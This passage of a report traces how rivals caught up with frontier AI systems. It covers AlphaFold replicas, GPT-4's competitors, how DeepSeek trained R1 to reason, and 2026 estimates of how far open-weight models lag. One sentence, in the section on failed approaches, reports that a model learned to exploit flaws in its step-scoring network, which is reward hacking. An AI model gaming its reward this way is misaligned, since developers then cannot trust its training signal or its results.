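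According to Rethink Priorities, the only organisations known to have built a GPT-3-like model within two years of GPT-3 were AI companies with more than $10 million in capital, or partnerships that included one. BLOOM, which the BigScience collaboration released in 2022, depended on support worth €3 million from French research agencies. In November 2022, two and a half years after GPT-3, Cottier was still 90% confident that nobody could freely download a model uncontroversially better than GPT-3.

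### AlphaFold, rebuilt from an outline

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. In 2020 the organisers of a contest called CASP14 asked teams to predict shapes that experimenters had measured but not yet made public. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won by a wide margin. DeepMind announced the result on 30 November but explained the method only in outline.

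An academic group at the University of Washington, whose own entry had come second, used that outline to build RoseTTAFold. Epoch AI lists what the group knew about AlphaFold 2:

- It compared the protein with related ones from other organisms, whose shared mutations hint at which parts of the chain touch.
- It used attention, a mechanism that lets a network weigh how much each part of its input bears on the others.
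- A single trained network went all the way from this input to a structure.
- Its last stage respected geometry, so that turning the protein in space turned the prediction with it.

The academic group did not know DeepMind's exact architecture, loss functions (the measures of error that training reduces) or improvements to the training process. DeepMind revealed these on 15 July 2021, seven and a half months after the contest result. The group published RoseTTAFold the same day.

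RoseTTAFold came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. On the contest's proteins, its average TM-score, which measures how well a predicted shape overlaps the real one, was 80.3%, against 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, so it fell about twice as far short of a perfect score. Epoch AI read these numbers off a chart, so they are approximate. The group trained RoseTTAFold for four weeks on 64 GPUs, using about half of AlphaFold 2's estimated compute. The smaller amount of compute may explain some of the difference in accuracy, but Epoch AI's Anson Ho guesses that AlphaFold 2 also made better use of its compute.

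DeepMind's July release included working code and the trained parameters, but not the training code. Biologists therefore no longer needed a replica to predict structures. In June 2022, OpenFold, an academic and industrial consortium, released a version that it had trained from scratch and that matched AlphaFold 2's accuracy. It also published the training code and data, which let other researchers retrain the model for new tasks and study how it learned.

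DeepMind was more restrictive with AlphaFold 3. The model also predicts how proteins combine with DNA, RNA and small molecules, which makes it valuable for designing drugs. The paper appeared in May 2024 with pseudocode (a step-by-step description that a computer can't run) and a website that limited daily use and barred commercial use. Many scientists objected, and DeepMind promised to release the code within six months.

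Other developers were faster. In August 2024 the Chinese company Baidu released HelixFold3 and reported accuracy comparable to AlphaFold 3's for common types of molecule. In September a start-up, Chai Discovery, released Chai-1 and reported that it correctly predicted how small molecules bind in 77% of cases on a standard test, compared with 76% for AlphaFold 3. Both results come from the companies' own tests. DeepMind published AlphaFold 3's code in November and offered the parameters to academics on request. Within days a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1, with training code and a licence that allowed commercial use.

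Other groups matched AlphaFold 3 faster than they had matched AlphaFold 2, even though DeepMind had withheld its code. They had detailed pseudocode from the first day and could start from open versions of AlphaFold 2. The restrictions probably also gave them a reason to hurry, because drug companies couldn't use DeepMind's model.

### GPT-4 and its rivals

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. It published the test results but withheld the model's size, architecture, training data and compute. GPT-4 then topped the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year. According to Epoch AI, the second-longest lead was o1's, at a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* names Claude 3 Opus as the model that overtook GPT-4. Anthropic released Opus on 4 March 2024, ten days short of a year after GPT-4's release.

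When Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it reported that the model beat the best published results on 30 of 32 benchmarks, but customers couldn't use it until February 2024. Google's best-known comparison, on a broad test of knowledge called MMLU, used a more elaborate answering method for Gemini than for GPT-4. When both models were given the same five worked examples and answered once, GPT-4 scored higher.

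Other early rivals were clearly weaker. In Epoch AI's data, the original GPT-4 scored 126.0 on the index, while Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 119.5, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro scored 116.9, and Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, scored 121.1. Epoch AI estimates that training Claude 2 took about a fifth of GPT-4's compute, and Mistral Large about half. These rough estimates fit the idea that the followers were short of compute.

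Open models took longer to match GPT-4. TIME, reporting on a 2024 Epoch AI study, put the lag at about 16 months, ending with Meta's release of Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. Meta had to use far more training compute to get there. Epoch AI estimates that Llama 2-70B, Meta's best open model in July 2023, used about one twenty-sixth of GPT-4's training compute, while Llama 3.1 405B used 1.8 times as much as GPT-4. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, released in September 2024, scored slightly above Meta's model with about a third of GPT-4's compute.

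These lags depend on the test and on the version of GPT-4. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four possible answers each, Epoch AI found that Claude 2 scored 35% and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 33%, which would put the first match at four months. But the margin of error was about 3 points, and guessing scores 25%, so the test barely distinguishes the two models. Meta's smaller Llama 3-70B had beaten the June version on both GPQA Diamond and the Epoch index by April 2024, 13 months after GPT-4's original release. The lag for open models is 16 months only when measured against the stronger March version. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* also found that Llama 3.1 405B took more than a year to reach GPT-4's level on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

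OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before releasing it. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus 19 months after that training ended. This gap overstates how far Anthropic's private capability lagged OpenAI's, because Anthropic presumably also finished its model some time before releasing it.

### What the followers were waiting for

Missing knowledge best explains the AlphaFold 2 lag. The Washington group was already among the strongest in its field and needed only a modest number of GPUs, yet its RoseTTAFold remained well short of AlphaFold 2 while DeepMind kept the details private. Even with the details, the OpenFold team took another 11 months to train a model that matched AlphaFold 2. By then biologists could use DeepMind's own parameters, so a replica was less urgent.

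DeepMind and Google lacked the insight that a model like GPT-3 would be so useful, and OpenAI couldn't have withheld that insight by keeping only the training method secret.

A lack of compute held back Leela Zero and EleutherAI. Both had a published method and working code, and in Leela Zero's case a better-equipped team used the same method to get a much stronger program within months. But lack of motive, along with costs that kept falling while Meta waited, seems the best explanation for most of the delay before OPT-175B. Meta could afford the project well before it started, and then finished training in under three months.

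The causes are harder to separate for GPT-4 because OpenAI kept its methods secret. The early rivals with less compute fell short, and Meta's open model surpassed GPT-4 once Meta had used more compute than OpenAI. But Google had enormous computing resources throughout and still needed at least nine months. Google may have lacked details that OpenAI kept secret, or it may have needed time to reorganise its research and train a model of that size.

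Where compute was the obstacle, better chips and algorithms made it a smaller one within a year or two. A follower trying to match a fixed capability can wait for costs to fall, but waiting doesn't help it catch up with the leader, who also gets cheaper compute.

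## How did rivals build reasoning models within months of the first?

OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, is a better test than GPT-4 of how much secrecy slows rivals. OpenAI kept GPT-4's method secret, but most of its rivals were also short of compute, so it is hard to tell how much the secrecy slowed them. When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it revealed the direction but hid the method. Training a model to reason turned out to be cheap for anyone who already had a strong language model.

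### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

Researchers had known since 2022 that language models solve more problems when prompted to write out their steps before answering, which is called a chain of thought. OpenAI reported that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve o1's chains of thought, and that the model had learned to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and change approach when stuck.

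OpenAI also published two charts of o1's accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. One showed accuracy rising with the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other showed it rising with the compute o1 used to reason before answering. These charts were probably the most useful part of the announcement to a rival, because they suggested that the approach would keep improving results as a developer used more compute.

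With one attempt per problem, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the AIME problems, o1-preview solved 44.6%, and the full o1, which OpenAI had not yet released, solved 74.4%. When a "learned scoring function" chose among 1,000 attempts at each problem, o1 reached 93%.

OpenAI did not disclose the algorithm, the source of the rewards, the training problems, the base model or the amount of compute. It published a few of o1-preview's chains of thought as examples, but ordinary users saw only a model-written summary. OpenAI gave several reasons for hiding the other chains of thought, including competitive advantage.

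### Who followed, and when

The AIME scores below are for the 2024 exam and come mostly from the developers' own tests.

| Date | Model and developer | Days after o1-preview | What outsiders got | AIME score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Nov 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview, DeepSeek | 69 | A chatbot | 52.5% |
| 27 Nov 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba | 76 | Open weights | 50.0% |
| 19 Dec 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, Google | 98 | Experimental access | 73.3% (January version) |
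| 20 Jan 2025 | R1, DeepSeek | 130 | Open weights and a paper | 79.8% |
| 20 Jan 2025 | Kimi k1.5, Moonshot | 130 | A paper and a chatbot | 77.5% |
| 31 Jan 2025 | s1-32B, Stanford and others | 141 | Weights, data and code | 56.7% |
| 5 Mar 2025 | QwQ-32B, Alibaba | 174 | Open weights | 79.5% |

DeepSeek (2024) claimed that its preview matched o1-preview on AIME and on MATH, another set of competition problems. DeepSeek let users read the whole chain of thought and published its own chart of accuracy rising with the length of the reasoning. *Reasoning Revealed* reports DeepSeek's figures, which show the preview leading on only three of six tests. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* says the preview had fewer parameters than R1 and a different base model. DeepSeek had therefore made the approach work on at least two models by January.

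Alibaba's Qwen team released QwQ-32B-Preview a week later. Willison (2024), in *QwQ*, described it as "clearly inspired by" OpenAI's work on o1.

A rival passed o1-preview's AIME score 69 days after OpenAI announced it. OpenAI also reported an AIME score of 74.4% that day for the unreleased o1, which no rival beat until DeepSeek and Moonshot both did 130 days later, on 20 January.

Some rivals may have had reasoning models working well before they released them. Anson Ho of Epoch AI heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement, which he found believable. Anthropic released its first public reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 24 February 2025, 165 days after that announcement. If the rumour is right, Anthropic spent most of that time on something other than reproducing the basic method. Ho points out that OpenAI had probably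 finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the two-week figure would understate the real lag.

After DeepSeek published R1's method, small teams began building reasoning models too. Within a week, researchers at Berkeley used reinforcement learning to teach a 3-billion-parameter model a number puzzle for under $30, and saw it begin to check its own work. The s1 team instead trained an existing model on 1,000 worked solutions from Google's Flash Thinking. The training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs.

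### Guesses that went wrong

Before January 2025, many outsiders who tried to reconstruct o1 pursued one of two more elaborate ideas. The first was a process reward model, a second network that scores each step of the reasoning rather than only the final answer. The second was Monte Carlo tree search, the procedure AlphaGo Zero used to explore possible moves. When applied to language, it tries several continuations of a partial solution, estimates how promising each is and spends more computation on the best.

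Five days after OpenAI announced o1, the blog post *what is o1; why is it a big deal?* (2024) said the company had probably combined reinforcement learning with tree search and possibly self-play. Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1* also tried to infer how the system worked from what it called "somewhat generic paragraphs". Sasha Rush and Daniel Ritter sorted the theories of 2024 into four groups. In the simplest, which they called guess and check, OpenAI sampled many attempts and trained on those that reached the right answer. This turned out to be closest to what DeepSeek did.

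The elaborate guesses were reasonable at the time. OpenAI had published a well-known paper on step-by-step rewards in 2023, and the "learned scoring function" in its o1 announcement sounded like a continuation of that work. Many leading laboratories had also aimed to combine language models with AlphaGo-style learning, according to Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*.

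Several replication projects built on these ideas in October and November 2024:

- *O1 Replication Journey*, from a team led by Shanghai Jiao Tong University, built trees of reasoning steps, scored the steps with a reward model, and turned both the wrong turns and the corrections into training texts. With 327 such examples, its model did about 8% better on MATH than one trained on clean solutions.
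- OpenR, from a group of British and Chinese universities, was an open toolkit that combined process rewards with search.
- Marco-o1, from a different team at Alibaba, used tree search and gained about six points on a test of grade-school arithmetic problems in English.

None of these projects reported results close to o1's on contest mathematics.

DeepSeek's researchers tried both ideas and abandoned them, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), their paper on the model. Process rewards had three problems. It was hard to define a step in general reasoning, and hard to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. The model also learned to exploit flaws in the scoring network, a failure known as reward hacking, and retraining that network took extra compute and complicated the process.

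Tree search failed for different reasons. The number of possible continuations grows far faster in text than in Go, where a position allows at most a few hundred moves. The researchers capped how many continuations the search could try from each point, which sometimes left the model stuck on a mediocre solution. The search also needed a second network to judge partial solutions, and they couldn't train one good enough for the model to keep improving.

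*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a reconstruction of how DeepSeek developed R1, places both failures early in the project. DeepSeek gave no dates for them, so they may have come before OpenAI's announcement or in response to it.

The researchers added that their failures don't prove these approaches can't work, and others have since had some success with them. In January 2025 a Microsoft team reported that rStar-Math, which uses tree search and a model that scores each step, raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH from 58.8% to 90.0%. *DeepSearch* (2025) added tree search to the reinforcement learning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. After 50 extra training steps, the model averaged 62.95% on six mathematics tests, compared with 61.78% after 325 extra steps of ordinary training. But that model was derived from R1, so the search refined an ability that simpler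 methods had already produced.

OpenAI has never published o1's method, so outsiders can't be certain that the guesses about it were wrong. But rivals didn't need the guessed techniques to match o1. Moonshot, working separately, also reported reaching o1's level without tree search or process rewards.

### How R1-Zero learned to reason

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model called R1-Zero, using reinforcement learning alone, with no human examples of good reasoning. The procedure was:

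1. Start from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model fresh from pretraining. It has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token.
2. Give it a question with a checkable answer, such as a contest mathematics problem, and ask for the reasoning first and the answer second.
3. Sample 16 different answers to the same question.
4. Score each answer by a fixed rule. In mathematics, a program compares the final answer with the correct one and awards 1 or 0. For code, it runs the program against test cases. A further reward goes to answers in the requested format.
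5. Compare the 16 scores to work out how much better or worse each answer was than the rest of its group.
6. Adjust the parameters so that the better answers become more likely and the worse ones less likely. Limits on the size of each change keep the training stable.
7. Repeat with new questions.

Each training step covered 32 questions and therefore 512 answers. DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps, which makes about 5.3 million answers in all.

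Step 5 uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It gives each answer an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i and G is the number of answers in the group. Suppose a group has four answers and only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 for the right answer and 0.0625 for each wrong one. Their average is 0.1875, so the standard deviation is the square root of 0.1875, or about 0.433. The right answer's advantage is 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer's is −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. Training therefore pushes the model strongly towards the right answer and less strongly away from each wrong one.

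If all four answers were right, or all four wrong, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from the question. So the method only works on problems the model already solves some of the time.

PPO, the usual algorithm for this kind of training, needs a second network about as large as the model itself to predict the final reward from a partial answer. This is especially hard for long chains of thought, because the model may later reverse what it has written. GRPO replaces the second network with the average reward of a group of answers to the same question. In DeepSeek's tests on a smaller model, PPO came close to GRPO after careful tuning, so a rival that didn't know about GRPO could probably have used PPO instead, with more compute.

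R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and to 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers. Its chains of thought grew longer, though DeepSeek did not reward length. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training and became common only after about step 8,000.

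But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought. To make R1, DeepSeek trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples, applied reinforcement learning, collected about 800,000 good answers for another round of training on examples, and finished with more reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and safety. These stages raised the score on AIME, a mathematics test, by only about two points, but they raised the score on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, from 53.6 to 92.3.

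### How close R1 came to o1, and what it cost

DeepSeek compared R1 with the version of o1 that OpenAI released in December 2024. It took o1's scores from official reports because o1 was difficult to access from mainland China.

| Test | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| Codeforces, programming contests (rating) | 2,061 | 2,029 |
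| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software bugs | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Aider-Polyglot, editing code | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| GPQA Diamond, difficult science questions | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 47.0% | 30.1% |

R1 equalled o1 in contest mathematics and programming, where DeepSeek had many problems with checkable answers to train on. It was well behind on factual recall, which depends more on what a model learned in pretraining. On the 2025 AIME, held after R1's release, R1 scored 75% and o1 scored 80%. This gap of less than one problem in fifteen suggests that R1 had not simply memorised the earlier exam.

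R1 did less well on tests that DeepSeek did not choose. On WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, it fell short of even o1-preview. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that no open model had caught up with o1's advance on WeirdML after 11 months. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) tested models on a game in which players combine elements to discover new ones. R1 came close to human performance but did worse than o1. It made more failed attempts at new combinations than o1 did, but no more successful ones. The 130-day match is therefore well supported for mathematics and contest programming, but doubtful for reasoning in general.

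DeepSeek did not publish a training cost for R1 until September 2025, when a peer-reviewed version by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, appeared in *Nature* with a long supplement. The costs assume that an H800, the Nvidia chip DeepSeek used, rents for $2 an hour:

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
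| Creating training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The two training runs used 512 chips for about 198 and 80 hours, less than 12 days altogether. The total cost given for them excludes salaries, failed experiments, preparatory work on a smaller model, and the base model, which DeepSeek had earlier priced at about $5.6 million at the same rental rate. Counting only the final training runs, teaching the model to reason therefore added roughly 5% to the cost of the base model.

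Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's R1, including its base model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and guesses that OpenAI's o1 took 4 × 10²⁵. The guess assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little computation for the reasoning stage. If so, the tenfold difference comes mostly from how the two companies trained their base models, and it is poor evidence that DeepSeek found a way to teach reasoning with less computation.

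### How much the announcement saved

Rivals already had something to work from when the first reasoning model came out in September 2024. DeepSeek had published GRPO in February, in a paper on mathematical reasoning. In July, Reuters had reported that OpenAI was working on a reasoning project code-named Strawberry, which gave rivals a hint of the direction two months early.

DeepSeek may have had a working version of the method before o1 came out. Its researchers trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from August 2024, with about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The model then scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. They write that they experimented on this model "prior to the launch" of o1, which could mean that they ran the experiment before the launch or only that the model was released before it. They chose an older model so that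 its training text couldn't contain any of o1's reasoning, but that reason would apply whenever they ran the experiment.

Better base models could also explain why so many developers succeeded at once. In DeepSeek's early trials, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters repeated themselves as their answers grew longer and barely improved on AIME, while models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters did improve. The small Qwen mathematics model also gained, presumably because it had seen so much mathematics in pretraining, so size was not the only factor. If base models had only just become good enough, several laboratories might have built reasoning models at about the same time without any help from OpenAI.

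DeepSeek's timing suggests that this is not the whole explanation. It had GRPO in February 2024 and a model of about 230 billion parameters in May, but it released no reasoning model until ten weeks after o1-preview. It may already have been working towards one, but it seems more likely that OpenAI's results persuaded DeepSeek and others to commit people and computing power to an idea they had been exploring on a smaller scale. Ho compares this kind of existence proof to the first four-minute mile.

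Nobody seems to have estimated how many months this saved. Cottier estimated that GPT-3 sped up similar work at DeepMind and Google by about six months. The saving from o1 may have been smaller because more laboratories were already close. OpenAI's announcement also did little to steer academic teams away from tree search and process rewards, and its mention of a scoring function may have encouraged them to pursue these methods.

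R1's release date depended partly on a separate project, V3, which supplied its base model. DeepSeek released V3 in late December 2024, less than four weeks before R1. A company without such a model would have had to spend months and millions of dollars building one, or start from someone else's. Alibaba's Qwen team also had good base models, and it released QwQ-32B only 44 days after R1's method became public. Willison (2025), in *QwQ-32B*, quotes the team's claim that the model performed comparably to R1 with about a twentieth of the parameters.

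## How far behind the leader are its rivals now?

On one general index, the strongest open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at the level the best closed model had reached 93 days earlier. (A closed model is one whose developer keeps the parameters private.) Other estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models four to ten months behind, and much of the variation comes from the choice of tests.

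Nearly all of these estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. Most leading open-weight models are Chinese and most leading closed ones are American, so people often read the estimates as China's lag behind the United States. This can mislead, because American open-weight models trail closed ones too. In December, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months further behind than Kimi.

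### The estimates

The longest series of estimates comes from Epoch AI. In October 2025 it estimated the average lag on its Capabilities Index since January 2023, and in May 2026 it estimated the average for the first five months of that year. In the autumn it added figures for a cyber version of the index and for a test of how well models reason about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly.

Two government bodies run their own tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro in the spring. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) then covered the model that probably replaced V4 Pro as the open-weight leader. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures only the ability to carry out cyberattacks.

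The most recent estimate, in Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), uses an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. SemiAnalysis built its own composite score from tests of agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. The table also includes a 2026 comparison across 17 benchmarks, which separates public tests from private ones.

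| Source | Date | Measure | Follower | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Oct 2025 | Capabilities Index, average since 2023 | Best open-weight model | 3.5 months (1.1 to 5.3) |
| CAISI | May 2026 | Nine tests in five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Capabilities Index, average for January to May | Best open-weight model | 4 months (6 by a stricter rule) |
| 17-benchmark comparison | 2026 | Nine public tests | Best open-weight model | 4 to 6 months |
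| 17-benchmark comparison | 2026 | Eight private tests | Best open-weight model | 8 to 10 months |
| CAISI | Jul 2026 | Overall; cyber only | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months; about 4 months |
| AISI | Jul 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated networks | GLM-5.2, V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| SemiAnalysis | Aug 2026 | Four tests of agents | Kimi K2.6; GLM-5.2 | 4.8 months; 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Sep 2026 | Furniture assembly | Open-weight models | About 7 months |
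| Epoch AI | Oct 2026 | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | 3 Dec 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | 3 Dec 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

CAISI named the closed models that GLM-5.2 resembled but did not give its lag in months. The lags in the table are the differences between the models' release dates.

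### Measuring a lag by threshold crossing

The simplest method needs only a benchmark and a list of release dates:

1. Set marks along the benchmark's scale, usually every five percentage points.
2. Start a clock when a closed model first reaches a mark.
3. Stop that clock when an open-weight model first reaches the same mark.
4. Record the elapsed time as the lag on the day the open-weight model came out.

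Suppose a closed model scores 52% in January, when no earlier model had passed 38%. It is the first to reach 40%, 45% and 50%. In July an open-weight model scores 47%, so the lag is six months at 40% and 45%, and still growing at 50%. The two six-month lags count as one measurement because they come from the same pair of models.

The 17-benchmark comparison collected about 110 readings this way and drew smoothed curves through them, one for public tests and one for private. The method is easy to check, but it assumes that the benchmark's operators tested every important model. If they skipped the open-weight model that reached a given score first, the measured lag is too long. The analysts had to judge which readings to discard for this reason, and an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, made the initial judgements. Luck also makes the measured lag too long. The first model to pass a given score is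 often one that scored a little above its true ability, and testers usually try more closed models than open ones, so closed models have more chances to pass early by luck.

Raschka counts the days from when a publicly available proprietary model first matched or exceeded an open model's score to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1, the first proprietary model at its level. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind because 29 more days had passed.

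A follower's lag is therefore about as short on release day as it will ever be. Between releases the lag grows by a day each day, and it drops when a better open-weight model appears. Epoch AI's 2026 estimate averages over this cycle. For every day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better.

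The estimated lag depends a good deal on what counts as a significant gap. Epoch AI repeatedly redrew its benchmark scores at random, recalculated the index each time, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the draws. A model can meet this generous standard while probably still being worse. When Epoch AI instead required a strictly higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

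Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. That is above GPT-5 (150.0), which OpenAI released in August 2025, but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which Google released on 18 November 2025. The stricter rule counts from Gemini 3 Pro's release, so K2.6 was 153 days, or about five months, behind on the day it came out.

### Measuring a lag with item response theory

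CAISI used item response theory, a statistical method borrowed from school examinations. When students take exams of unequal difficulty, their raw percentages don't show who is better. Item response theory estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, based on which questions each student got right. CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions.

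In the version CAISI uses, a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The model's chance of success is the logistic function of its ability minus the difficulty. The model succeeds half the time when ability equals difficulty, 73% of the time when ability is higher by 1, and 88% of the time when ability is higher by 2. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded successes and failures.

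The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ). So if one model is more able than another, its odds are better by the same factor on every task. CAISI scales ability so that 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in odds. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Opus 4.6's 199-point lead over V4 gives it odds about 3.1 times as good (10^(199/400)). On a task that V4 solves half the time, the formula predicts that Opus 4.6 would succeed 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 93%.

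To convert the gap from points to months, CAISI plotted American models' abilities against their release dates. The frontier had been at about V4's level eight months earlier, when OpenAI released GPT-5.

The method puts models on one scale even if they didn't all take the same tests, and it uses results from every task instead of measuring when a score passes a threshold. Its weakness is that it gives each model a single ability, which implies that Opus 4.6 should beat V4 on every benchmark. V4 scored higher on four of the nine, three in mathematics and one in science, while Opus 4.6 was far ahead in abstract reasoning, software and cyber. A single number averages over these differences, so it depends on how the fields are weighted. CAISI weighted its five fields equally, and V4's score in abstract reasoning came from one test, ARC-AGI-2, on which it solved 46% of the tasks to Opus 4.6's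 63%. Someone who cared mainly about mathematics would put V4 much less than eight months behind the frontier.

### Two months or eight for DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek reported that V4 was roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI estimated that V4 was eight months behind the leading models.

A faulty setup is an unlikely explanation. CAISI ran V4 on chips it rented, using the settings DeepSeek recommended, and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. CAISI also committed to its list of tests before seeing the results, while DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report.

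Software engineering gives the clearest comparison, because CAISI used both a public test and a private one. On SWE-bench Verified, a well-known public collection of real bugs to fix, V4 solved 74% and Opus 4.6 solved 79%, a gap of 5 points. On PortBench, a private test CAISI built in which models rewrite a program in a different programming language, V4 scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%, a gap of 16 points.

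Contamination would produce this pattern. A benchmark is contaminated when its questions, or close copies of them, have entered a model's training data, so a high score partly reflects memory. Developers can also tune a model towards a public test without using its questions. SemiAnalysis describes how easily developers can build training exercises that closely mimic a benchmark's tasks.

But contamination can't be the full explanation. CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking puzzles, is also public, and CAISI put V4 at 32% on it against 46% for Opus 4.6. V4 seems to have been weaker in some areas that DeepSeek's report didn't cover. PortBench may also separate strong models from weaker ones better than SWE-bench Verified does, regardless of contamination. A lag of two months may be about right for work that resembles familiar benchmarks, but CAISI's figure is the better guide for unfamiliar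 work.

CAISI also found GLM-5.2 further behind than Z.ai had claimed. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7, then two months old, and the newer Opus 4.8. On PortBench, CAISI measured 42% for GLM-5.2 and 61% for Opus 4.8, and it judged GLM-5.2 significantly worse than even Opus 4.6.

CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was still about six months behind the leader overall, compared with about eight months for V4. Some of that difference may come from a change of tests rather than better performance. The later assessment lists no test of abstract reasoning, where V4 had done badly, and GLM-5.2 scored within about two points of V4 on seven of the eight tests that both models took. CAISI did find a real gain on the hacking puzzles.

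### Public and private tests

Across the 17 benchmarks, the lag was 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Epoch AI also notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, so it thinks its four-month estimate may be too low.

In November 2026 Artificial Analysis rebuilt its main Intelligence Index so that developers can't train on most of it, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the revised index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. This 18-point gap can't be compared directly with Raschka's three-month gap, which was measured on a separate Progress Index that Artificial Analysis keeps on a common scale over time.

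Kimi K3.1 Pro is also very uneven. Moonshot's comparison table appears in the Chinese news report IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*:

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, software engineering | 75.5 | 67.4 | 74.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, command-line tasks | 65.7 | 57.9 | 58.2 |
| ProgramBench, programming | 31.5 | 53.5 | 50.0 |
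| HLE-Diamond, very hard academic questions | 39.4 | 55.1 | 65.8 |
| ExploitBench, attacks on a web browser's code | 74.7 | 83.0 | 100 |

The first two rows alone suggest no lag. But Agent Arena, which estimates quality from how real users' sessions go, ranked the model 13th overall and first among open-weight models.

SemiAnalysis had a similar experience with the previous Kimi model, K3. It scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the firm's composite of agent tests, but the firm's staff preferred Fable for daily work. They credit Anthropic's better software around the model, but also say that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for real work.

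The private tests also have biases, and some make the lag look too long. Testers who want to keep their questions secret avoid sending them to a Chinese developer's servers. They often use other companies that host the model instead, and faults in the hosting sometimes lower its scores. Some "private" tests are also less private for closed developers. OpenAI, for example, has had access to problems from FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. These effects probably don't account for a difference of four months, but they are a reason not to treat the private figure as exact.

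### Testing conditions

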